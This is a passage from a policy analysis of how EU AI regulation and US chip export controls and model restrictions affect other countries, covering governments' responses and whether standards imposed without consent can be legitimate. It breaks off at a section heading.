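The other 89 percent of releases reached the EU on time, but that does not prove that EU law shaped them. A developer may have built one version that complied with EU law, or the law may have required no changes. The developer may also have released the same model with different filters in different countries, which GovAI's data would not show because GovAI recorded only the date of each release, not its contents.

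A company can delay a product in one market while still offering the same model there, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Opus. The web app reached the EU 71 days after the United States, but software developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so whatever delayed the app did not require Anthropic to build a separate European model.

GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in either market in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American national security policy may now hinder European access more than European regulation does.

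### Safety frameworks at the frontier

Frontier developers generally publish one safety framework for the whole company, so changes prompted by the EU's Code of Practice can affect users everywhere. There are signs that the Code has influenced some frameworks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) credits some of its terminology to the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the only one the company signed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 with new sections on harmful manipulation and on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The Code also covers manipulation and loss of control.

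Developers began writing frontier AI safety policies more than a year before the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches the measures in a late draft of the Code with relevant passages from documents that more than a dozen companies had already published. Where the Code repeats an existing practice, a company that continues it is not necessarily responding to the EU.

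The Code might still matter by stopping companies from abandoning their commitments. Zhu offers some evidence on this. Of about 300 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, those 230 changes make up just under half of the total.

Google DeepMind, for example, made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. An earlier version gave progress at twice the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The later version refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates, which leaves the company more room to decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

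Signing the Code does not seem to predict whether a company strengthens or weakens its commitments, though there are too few revisions to be sure. Meta refused to sign but added 57 commitments in a single revision, more than any other developer. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. xAI was therefore able to use the EU's vocabulary while loosening many of its own commitments.

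A weaker promise does not necessarily breach the Code, because the old promise may have gone further than the Code requires. The classifications are also open to question, because Zhu used language models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models' classifications agreed well on whether commitments had become weaker or stronger, but less well on whether companies had properly announced the changes.

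Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from its main safety policy to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If laws became less strict, the company could revise the framework without changing its voluntary policy. The framework's changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changes.

The Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office would be more useful, but the public generally cannot read them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what developers disclose, concluded that EU policy had minimal effect on corporate transparency. The EU could not yet impose penalties, and the Code had appeared midway through the scoring.

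The training data summaries that the Act requires are public, so people outside the EU can read them too. Before enforcement began, large developers published far less than the law required, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. There had been some progress by August 2026, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many summaries did not make clear which models they covered. Google used one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones.

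None of this shows whether a user in Nairobi gets the same safeguards as a user in Berlin. Researchers could test that by sending identical dangerous requests from both cities and comparing the refusals, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Different refusals would suggest a regional filter, while matching refusals would mean the developer has one global standard, though not necessarily because of the EU.

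### Laws in other countries

EU rules can also spread when legislatures copy them, but so far few have. A CEPA survey of the situation in about mid-2025 found that Peru stood out as an imitator and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws. Canada's bill, however, had already lapsed in January 2025, when its parliamentary session ended.

| Country | What it took from the EU | What it did differently |
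|---|---|---|
| Norway | The Act itself | Little, because it belongs to the EU's single market |
| Peru | The general approach, in two AI laws | Oversight may be too weak to enforce them |
| Brazil | A bill that sorts systems by risk | Weakened some rules for high-risk systems after industry objected |
| South Korea | The language of risk and transparency | No compulsory outside audit; low fines |
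| Switzerland | Compatibility, to protect its exporters | Amends existing laws to implement a Council of Europe treaty |
| Britain, Japan and Singapore | Very little | Guidance for each sector, or voluntary and flexible rules |

Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. In their 2026 overview of AI regulation, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO still listed only a data protection law for Brazil, but the overview is incomplete and leaves out Peru.

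South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Its highest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), far below the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act. A developer in Seoul that sells in Germany therefore risks much larger fines from the EU than from its own government.

CEPA gives several reasons why governments have not copied the Act. The law is complicated, it imposes high costs before a product goes on sale, and the EU adopted it before international discussions had produced a common approach. Many governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI, whereas they broadly agreed on the need to protect privacy.

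According to a summary by AI World, the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the EU's AI Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which may protect fundamental rights less well once other countries adopt them.

Some governments have drawn on models from outside the EU. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana used UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics in their national strategies. UNESCO has an interest in reporting its own influence, but these cases fit Crum's view that governments learn from several sources. The recommendation is not binding, but Kenya had a vote on it, which it did not have on the AI Act.

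### American pressure on EU rules

American pressure could limit the EU's influence by leading the EU to weaken its rules or by making companies less willing to apply them outside Europe. The US government has already linked tariff relief to changes in EU digital laws. American critics also object to the AI Act itself. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines fall heavily on American companies, could deter investment and may help China catch up. If so, American companies must be taking steps to comply in Europe, but this does not show that they take the same steps elsewhere.

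The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems has more than one plausible cause. Software Improvement Group (2026), a company that sells compliance services, points to heavy pressure from the US administration, technology companies and lobby groups. The newsletter AI Central attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, without which companies would have struggled to show compliance. The EU left its rules for frontier models largely unchanged, even though they mostly affect American companies, which may suggest that American pressure was not the main cause.

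The delay also postpones the best tests of earlier forecasts. Like Siegmann and Anderljung, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that the Act would change regulated products such as medical devices outside Europe. It also expected worldwide changes to connected platforms such as LinkedIn, which cannot easily separate European users' data from everyone else's. But hiring software built for one country might follow EU rules only in Europe.

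One of Brookings' smaller predictions can already be tested. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people in the EU when they are talking to a chatbot. Brookings expected most websites to add the notice worldwide because it costs almost nothing. Brookings was less sure about phone apps, since companies already make different versions for different countries.

The Brussels Times article argues that American hostility to EU rules has also led some companies to redesign only their European services. Political pressure at home raises the cost of extending EU rules to American users, so a company that might otherwise have chosen one global version could decide to make two.

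### California's law and companies' own motives

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that both regimes rely on the same kind of document. A developer that revised its safety framework in spring 2026 could have been responding to either regime or both.

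Zhu compared three revisions completed before California's law took effect with five completed afterwards. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment fell from 78 to 72 percent, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law caused the drop. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the similarities between state bills, EU rules and company frameworks to a "complex coevolution" in which governments and companies influence each other.

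Provisions that appear in only one law make it easier to tell which law changed developers' behavior. The EU's code covers harmful manipulation, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk concentrates on weapons, serious crimes including cyberattacks, and loss of control. If developers add protections against manipulation for users everywhere, the EU is a more likely cause than California. But they might also add them because their own researchers are worried or customers ask for them.

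Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Nearly all leading Western developers sell in Europe and fall under California's law, and developers to which neither applies tend to differ in other ways, such as being Chinese. Comparing a company before and after a law only partly solves the problem, because its models become more capable in the meantime and may need stronger safeguards anyway.

The AI Office has better evidence than outside researchers because signatories send it every update to their frameworks. It could ask them which safeguards apply only in Europe and publish the answers without revealing how the safeguards work.

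## What excluded governments have said and done

Foreign governments have responded to American AI controls on three main occasions: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026, and the November 2026 licence requirement for chips sent to five countries. Politicians in allied countries were often blunt about the June order. The Southeast Asian governments affected in November mostly promised to cooperate. Nearly all of them talked about access to the technology, and very few discussed how much risk the American rules allow.

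### The EU's lower tier in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the EU. Ten member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were among the 18 favoured countries, and the other 17 member states would have had quotas. AI Frontiers describes this as a split between western Europe and much of the east, although Austria, Luxembourg and Portugal were also in the lower tier.

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced the rule. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some member states and that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland's government also protested.

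The tiers also fitted badly with the EU's single market. A company in Berlin can normally send a server to Warsaw without asking any European authority, but a server containing advanced chips could have needed an American licence. The two commissioners wanted all 27 countries to be able to buy chips without limits, and did not discuss whether quotas were a sensible way to limit dangerous AI. Washington abandoned the rule before any of the 17 had to choose between accepting its quota and signing an arrangement for a larger one, so nobody knows how many would have signed.

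### Allies after the June 2026 order

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that this is what can happen with "overreliance on certain models", and that having only one option is never a good idea (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). He also said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). He criticised dependence on a single supplier but did not dispute the American government's right to issue the order. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so he had reason to be tactful.

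French and Dutch politicians were blunter. According to AI Frontiers, Gabriel Attal, who was running for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right joined the calls for AI sovereignty, meaning national or European control over the technology. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, warned of "digital colonization" unless Europe built its own models. None of the five was speaking for a government, so their remarks are better evidence of what they thought voters wanted to hear than of French or Dutch policy.

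The British government and the EU lobbied for exemptions. On 22 June, Chandler (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* that the Trump administration reportedly would not grant Britain's request. British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards but had no part in the decision to withdraw it. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were studying or trying out.

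EU and American officials also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Chandler reported no commitment from Washington. No ally appears to have got separate terms for Fable 5, and customers in London and Brussels regained access at the same time as customers in Nairobi.

European officials had complained about access before the order. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls hearing foreign diplomats' frustration that Project Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants. He also quotes Virkkunen calling the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Virkkunen had made much the same argument in early June, before the order, when she presented an EU plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

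White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that the administration was working with AI companies on security concerns that affected "both the United States and our allies". He did not mention working with the allies.

### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November

BIS announced the November rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. Two Singaporean ministries replied within a day. They described the country as a trusted business hub and said they did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent or violate" other countries' laws. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the ministries were also asking American officials how Singaporean companies could get "trusted access", and promised to protect legitimate companies' supply of chips.

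The ministries said they would act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, which is a narrower promise than enforcing US laws. Prosecutors had already used Singapore's laws this way in February 2025, when they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips, but the alleged offence was lying to the seller, which is illegal in Singapore regardless of BIS's rules.

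Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. Ang reports that she told CNBC, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment." Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

None of the three governments publicly rejected the rule. Denouncing it would annoy Washington and praising it might annoy Beijing, so they have a good deal to lose either way. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which has attracted both American and Chinese technology companies.

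### Malaysia

Malaysia began screening chip exports before BIS required licences to sell chips there. In July 2025 the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips from Malaysia needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The ministry was responding to American concern about smuggling, but Malaysia made the rule and sets the penalties for breaking it.

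Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres on 18 November to comply with the new American rule, which took effect the next day. He said it would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to explain how licensing would work and what data centres could still provide to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements.

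Johari was firmer about the accusation behind the rule, saying Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of American rules. He wanted to know who had done it and to see the shipping documents, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." Malaysia also asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers so it could enforce the controls.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a recent meeting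 in Manila.

BIS's published rule concerns chips going into Malaysia and does not include the limit Anwar refused. He may have been describing a separate demand made in the trade talks, or he may have misunderstood the rule. Either way, his speech is poor evidence that Malaysia has accepted the licence requirement.

Anwar said he accepted because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Five days later he was still negotiating, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects and warned that tens of thousands of workers could suffer. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he called the matter quite worrying but under control for now.

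Anwar had also raised the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to discuss them with Indonesia's president. He argued that a common position among members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would strengthen each country's case. ASEAN had no such position as of 6 December. Its members may find it hard to agree on one, because each could gain from an exemption that its neighbours did not get. If BIS removed Singapore from the list and left Malaysia on it, some data-centre investment would probably move from Malaysia to Singapore.

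### Brazil

The Brazilian government's first public response was cautious. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported on 17 November that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's administration was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports.

Brazil's software industry association, ABES, warned that the rule could raise costs and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage, since their American-owned competitors in Brazil need no country licence. It urged the government to join the industry in raising the matter with American officials, according to Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*.

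Brazilian journalists asked why their country was on the list. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that BIS identified no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of a particular diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason is the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a large data centre.

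Lula's government is willing to confront Washington formally. In the same week as the chip rule, it asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to investigate new American tariffs. The United States blocked the request on 24 November, but under WTO rules it cannot block a second one. In *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*, Galão (2026) expects the second request in December. Brazil does not appear to have brought a similar complaint about chips, perhaps because the tariffs cost it more. A complaint about export controls would also be harder to win, because WTO members can defend such controls on grounds of national security.

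Galão adds that Trump has said he wants to stop American companies from building data centres abroad and has threatened to tax those that continue. If he follows through, Brazil could lose some of the American investment that the exemption still allows.

### China, BRICS and the United Nations

China has objected to American chip controls longer than any other government. It filed a WTO complaint in December 2022, but the complaint has not produced a ruling. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Its commerce ministry called the AI Diffusion Rule a flagrant violation of international trade rules.

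In Shanghai in July 2025, China's Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in the city. The 13-point action plan that China published with the proposal covers computing infrastructure, shared standards and help for developing countries. Its safety section recommends risk assessments, testing and stricter management for riskier systems. Like the EU's code of practice, the plan does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

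China's objection to unilateral controls is less convincing because it has shown that it would use the same kind of power where it controls the supply. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The ministry said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The requirements closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. China suspended them the next month under a truce with the United States.

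Other countries have supported parts of China's argument. In September 2023 the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" in a joint declaration with China in Havana. In July 2025 BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, said that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and that developing countries needed access to the technology. Four of the five countries on BIS's November list already had ties to BRICS, Brazil and Indonesia as members and Malaysia and Thailand as partners. But none of the four governments answered BIS in November by raising the group's objection to leaving AI governance to a few powerful states.

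The UN General Assembly has passed several resolutions on AI, including one proposed by the United States in March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI and one proposed by China in July 2024 on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and the United States supported the Chinese text. The wording was general enough for many rival governments to accept. Neither resolution is binding or sets a limit on risk.

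In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and the next in New York in 2027. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Many of America's allies voted in favour, along with China and the developing countries. American diplomats argued that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

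That vote is the best measure of how many governments want a UN role in AI, but it does not show that they want the UN to take over decisions about chips or models. The panel assesses evidence and does not make rules, and the Geneva meeting could not make binding decisions. Both deal only with civilian AI, whereas the United States justifies its controls on national security grounds. The General Assembly, where Malaysia and Kenya each have a vote, cannot grant them export licences.

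### Objections to EU rules

The United States has objected to the EU's AI rules more loudly than any other foreign government. It had no vote on the AI Act, which makes it an excluded state in this case, though it can threaten tariffs. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Two months later, the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models.

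Most developing countries have been quieter about the EU's AI Act, probably because few of their companies sell frontier models in Europe. Fear of the EU is an unlikely reason, since 17 governments, including those of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, wrote to EU leaders in September 2023 to protest against a law that bars goods linked to deforestation. They called the law unilateral and said it ignored local conditions. It affects palm oil, coffee and beef, which are large exports for these countries. There appears to be no comparable joint letter about the AI Act, but the same governments may well object if its postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to cost their software exporters money.

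### Six kinds of objection, and a seventh

The objections fall into six broad kinds, to which the allies' comments in June add dependence.

| Objection | Who raised it | What they said or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| No seat | China and BRICS; a UAE assistant foreign minister | A central role for the UN; a place for strategic partners in the American process |
| No notice | Malaysia, indirectly | Official communication of the November requirements |
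| No reasons | Malaysia; Brazilian journalists | Evidence of diversion |
| No appeal | China | A WTO ruling on chip controls |
| Unequal treatment | European Commission; Brazil's software industry | Equal access for all EU members; concern about the exemption for American-owned companies |
| Lost development | Malaysia; the G77 with China | Protection for jobs and industry; an end to technological monopolies |
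| Dependence | Canada's prime minister; the EU's technology chief | More suppliers, including domestic ones |

Governments rarely complain about procedure. One of Anthropic's customers brought the lawsuit over the June order, and no government appears to have publicly demanded a formal right to appeal the order. Britain and the EU instead asked for exemptions, which would have helped them at once. A right of appeal might have taken years to negotiate and would have helped every other country too.

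In their complaints about dependence, Carney and Virkkunen mainly wanted their own side to change what it buys and builds, which they can pursue without American consent. Critics who object instead to having no say in American decisions want the United States to change how it makes them.

### Losing access or the strictness of the standard

Hardly any governments have objected to American controls by saying that a safety threshold was too low or a test too demanding. The chip rules do not require safe models, and the Commerce Department never published the standard behind the June order, so governments had no stated safety level to dispute. Their failure to dispute one does not mean that they find the remaining risk acceptable.

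Singapore wants trusted access for its companies, the EU discussed a trusted partner scheme, and Malaysia offered to help enforce the export controls if it received the necessary information. Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted security and reporting conditions in return for chips. These governments seem willing to accept fairly strict checks if the supply is reliable, which suggests that losing access bothers them more than strictness does. However, the checks are mostly about who holds the chips. Nobody has asked Malaysia to make its developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and it might object if asked.

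The clearest objections to a risk level itself came from Aura Salla and Vance. Salla, the member of the European Parliament who did not want Anthropic's models, thought their safeguards were too weak, while Vance thought European regulation was too strict. Salla did not represent a government, and Vance was also defending American companies from the cost of compliance.

### Strategic statements and silence

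A dependent government has good reason to promise cooperation whether or not it agrees with the rule, so its promise is weak evidence of agreement. BIS has said that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and Anwar values Malaysia's exports to the United States at 100 billion ringgit, or roughly $24 billion. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95 percent of governments that agreed with the rule would promise to comply, and so would 85 percent of those that resented it but needed the chips. An observer who thought Malaysia's government was equally likely to be either kind should, after hearing the promise, raise the probability that it agreed from 50 percent to only about 53 percent (95 ÷ 180).

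Criticism can be strategic too. A presidential candidate gains from sounding tough on Washington, and a government may exaggerate its losses to get a better deal. Anwar gave his warning about jobs while he was negotiating, so he had reason to give it whether or not it was accurate.

Most of the world's governments said nothing prominent about the June order, and their silence is even harder to interpret. Some probably did not notice an interruption of less than three weeks, some may have complained in private, and others may have welcomed the withdrawal of a model that was good at hacking. Kenya's silence, for example, is consistent with any of these. Governments can still file comments on the November rule. A detailed objection there would be better evidence of a government's view than a press statement, though a country negotiating for an exemption may prefer not to put one on record.

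### Compliance and spending

Governments take on more work and risk when they act than when they make statements. Malaysia's permits, Indonesia's raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary and Singapore's prosecutions all took official time and risked putting off investors. They are good evidence that these governments help to limit diversion. They do not show why the governments help, since each also has its own interest in stopping fraud and protecting its reputation.

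Spending on national computing suggests that governments do not want to rely on foreign suppliers indefinitely. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these projects began before the June order, so it cannot have caused them. Britain, for example, announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 and a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan in early June. France, however, cited the loss of Anthropic's models when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware.

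These sums are small compared with what American companies invest. Britain's two programmes total about $2 billion, less than 2 percent of the $125 billion that AI Frontiers expected Meta alone to invest in 2026. The EU has scaled down its plans for very large AI data centres and repeatedly delayed a law meant to expand its cloud industry. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that the British government still spends 90 percent of its cloud budget with large American providers. Boost has a commercial interest in that spending, but the government's recent contracts with Amazon and Google support his general point.

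Allies have not publicly threatened to withhold what the United States needs from them either. AI Frontiers notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and suggests that these and other middle powers could bargain together. So far, more governments have chosen to work with the United States. Kerry reports that 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains.

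Public computing projects often depend on the same American chips. Brazil plans to spend about 1 billion reais on a supercomputer for its national scientific computing laboratory, partly to rely less on foreign infrastructure. Queiroz points out that the machine may need thousands of advanced processors and that BIS's country requirement makes no exception for public institutions. The Brazilian government may have to wait for an American licence before building the machine, depending on which chips it chooses.

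## Whether imposed AI standards need consent to be legitimate

Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to follow the American chip rule of November 2026, but he did not say that the United States had a right to make it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate in a sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in a normative sense if it actually has that right. Government statements are weak evidence of what governments believe, and they are not evidence of whether an institution has the right to rule.

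An institution can make good rules without having the right to rule. According to Buchanan and Keohane, people under a legitimate institution have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has such a reason even when a rule seems silly. Malaysia complies with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for other reasons. It wants chips, fears import restrictions and may dislike smuggling anyway. If BIS has no right to make rules for Malaysia, the Malaysian government does nothing wrong when it helps its companies find another supplier.

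### The argument from consent

Critics of imposed standards can put their objection as an argument with three premises:

- Rules bind a state only if it has accepted them.
- Access conditions bind excluded states in practice.
- Excluded states have not accepted these conditions.

If all three are true, the conclusion seems to be that access conditions have no legitimate authority over excluded states.

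Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Other kinds of international law need less consent. In 2004 the 15 members of the UN Security Council ordered every country to adopt laws, including export controls, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Most countries had no vote on the order, although they had all accepted the Council's powers by joining the UN.

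Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that state consent matters morally as much as the premise assumes. Many governments abuse their own citizens and do not represent them, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. In response to those who defend the veto as protection for weak states, Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from those acting within them.

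They do accept a narrower principle, that a global institution should be presumed illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The presumption has exceptions. If a democracy wages an unjust war, its objections do not discredit an institution that tries to stop the war. By the same reasoning, a democracy that let its companies release extremely dangerous models could not make a foreign restriction illegitimate just by objecting. But Brazil has done nothing comparable, and as a democracy that never agreed to the November rule, it has a stronger complaint than a dictatorship would.

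The principle that a treaty binds only states that consent to it concerns legal duties, whereas an access condition puts practical pressure on excluded states by penalizing refusal. The US central bank also imposes costs on Malaysian borrowers when it raises interest rates, and few people think it needs Malaysia's consent. A critic who says access conditions need consent because they bind excluded states in practice therefore has to argue that some kinds of practical pressure need the same justification as legal authority.

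That addition is plausible when a government uses the pressure to change another government's policies. BIS has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so it is trying to influence Malaysia's government. The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline did not call for changes to any foreign government's laws. The EU AI Act sets requirements for companies that want to sell in Europe and leaves their home governments free to regulate as they like.

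Excluded states have mostly not accepted these conditions, though some governments have accepted parts of them. The United Arab Emirates negotiated, and Malaysia already required its own permits for exporting American AI chips. Companies also accept conditions when they sign a purchase contract, but the public may not have agreed. A data-centre company in Johor, for example, can accept inspections of its own building, but it cannot accept a risk on behalf of people whose hospital might be attacked by a customer's model.

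### Nobody is owed chips

Defenders of access conditions can reply that the United States has no duty to sell chips to Malaysia. They can argue that if it may refuse to sell any, it may also offer to sell some on conditions, since the offer gives Malaysia an option it would not otherwise have. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must provide something merely because it has the means and nobody else is doing it. The ability of American companies to equip data centres in Nairobi does not by itself oblige the American government to let them.

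The reply has legal and moral limits. WTO members have promised one another not to ban or ration exports in general, with exceptions for security and other purposes, so Malaysia has some claim to trade with American companies unless an exception applies. Morally, an acceptable condition on a sale must have some connection with a good reason for refusing to sell. A person who owns the only well in a desert may have no duty to give away water, but most people would object if the owner sold it only to those who promised to vote a certain way.

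A requirement that a data centre protect its chips from theft is connected to the purpose of the export control, because theft could defeat that purpose. Such a connection is harder to find for the exemption that lets an American-owned data centre in Malaysia avoid the country licence that a Malaysian-owned one needs.

### When a choice is empty

The EU can make a similar defence, since a developer in Seoul chooses to sell in Germany and can sell elsewhere if it dislikes the AI Act. But when one option is much worse than the other, choosing the better one may be only weak evidence of consent. Buchanan and Keohane discuss a weak democracy that joins the WTO. Staying out would seriously harm it, so they consider its membership hardly voluntary and do not think its consent is enough to make the WTO legitimate.

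A high cost of refusal cannot settle the matter alone, because good offers are also costly to refuse. It also matters whether the supplier has made the alternatives worse. Suppose again that American chips are worth $10 billion to a country and another supplier's chips are worth $5 billion. The country will accept American conditions that cost it up to $5 billion. If the United States then threatens import restrictions that would cost the country $4 billion, refusing is worth only $1 billion, and the threat alone has raised the cost of the conditions the country will accept to as much as $9 billion.

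The United States has used both kinds of power. Much of its advantage comes from American companies designing better chips, which harms no one. But BIS has also made the alternatives worse. It warned in May 2025 that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend chips, could break American export law, and its November rule makes it harder for companies in the listed countries to have their own designs made in a Taiwanese factory. It is inconsistent to tell a country that it is free to buy elsewhere while discouraging it from doing so.

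Advance notice also matters, because a government that learns of a condition three years ahead can develop other suppliers or negotiate with its neighbours. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, so a Malaysian company with servers on order had no time to prepare. The developer in Seoul is in a better position, because the EU published its rules for general-purpose models a year before they applied, and there are large markets outside Europe. It has a real choice, though a costly one. A country that wants to train large models has much less of a choice, because no other supplier's chips are currently an adequate substitute.

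### Trade between two foreign parties

A government that refuses to sell decides what happens to goods in its own country. US re-export rules also cover the sale of American chips by a Singaporean company to a Vietnamese one, even if neither does business in the United States. The Singaporean company already owns the chips and wants to sell them, so the argument that nobody is owed American chips does not apply to this sale.

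Controlling some resales makes practical sense, because the original restriction would achieve little if anyone could buy a chip in Singapore and send it to a forbidden customer. A buyer who promised not to resell has also accepted the limit, much as a tenant accepts a ban on subletting. The justification weakens with each step away from that buyer.

A Taiwanese factory that makes chips with American equipment may have accepted American terms when it bought the equipment. But BIS first applied its foreign direct product rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the rule also covers chips made on machines that factories already owned, so BIS changed the terms for those machines after the sale. A Malaysian company that buys the chips did not buy the equipment or make any promise about it.

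European governments objected to American export controls on foreign companies long before AI. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this violated international law. A Dutch subsidiary of an American company then refused to deliver seismic sensors that a French company had ordered for the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them, finding that international law did not support the American claim of jurisdiction. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

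The principle would also be unworkable if every supplier used it. An advanced chip depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. If each of these countries could veto every later sale, a buyer in Malaysia might face three conflicting laws. In 2025, China briefly claimed a similar power over foreign goods containing its rare earths. An American official who thinks China had no right to do that needs to explain why the United States does. The official could answer that American controls prevent a serious danger to everyone, but then the right would depend on the danger, not on who made the equipment.

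### Everyone affected should have a say

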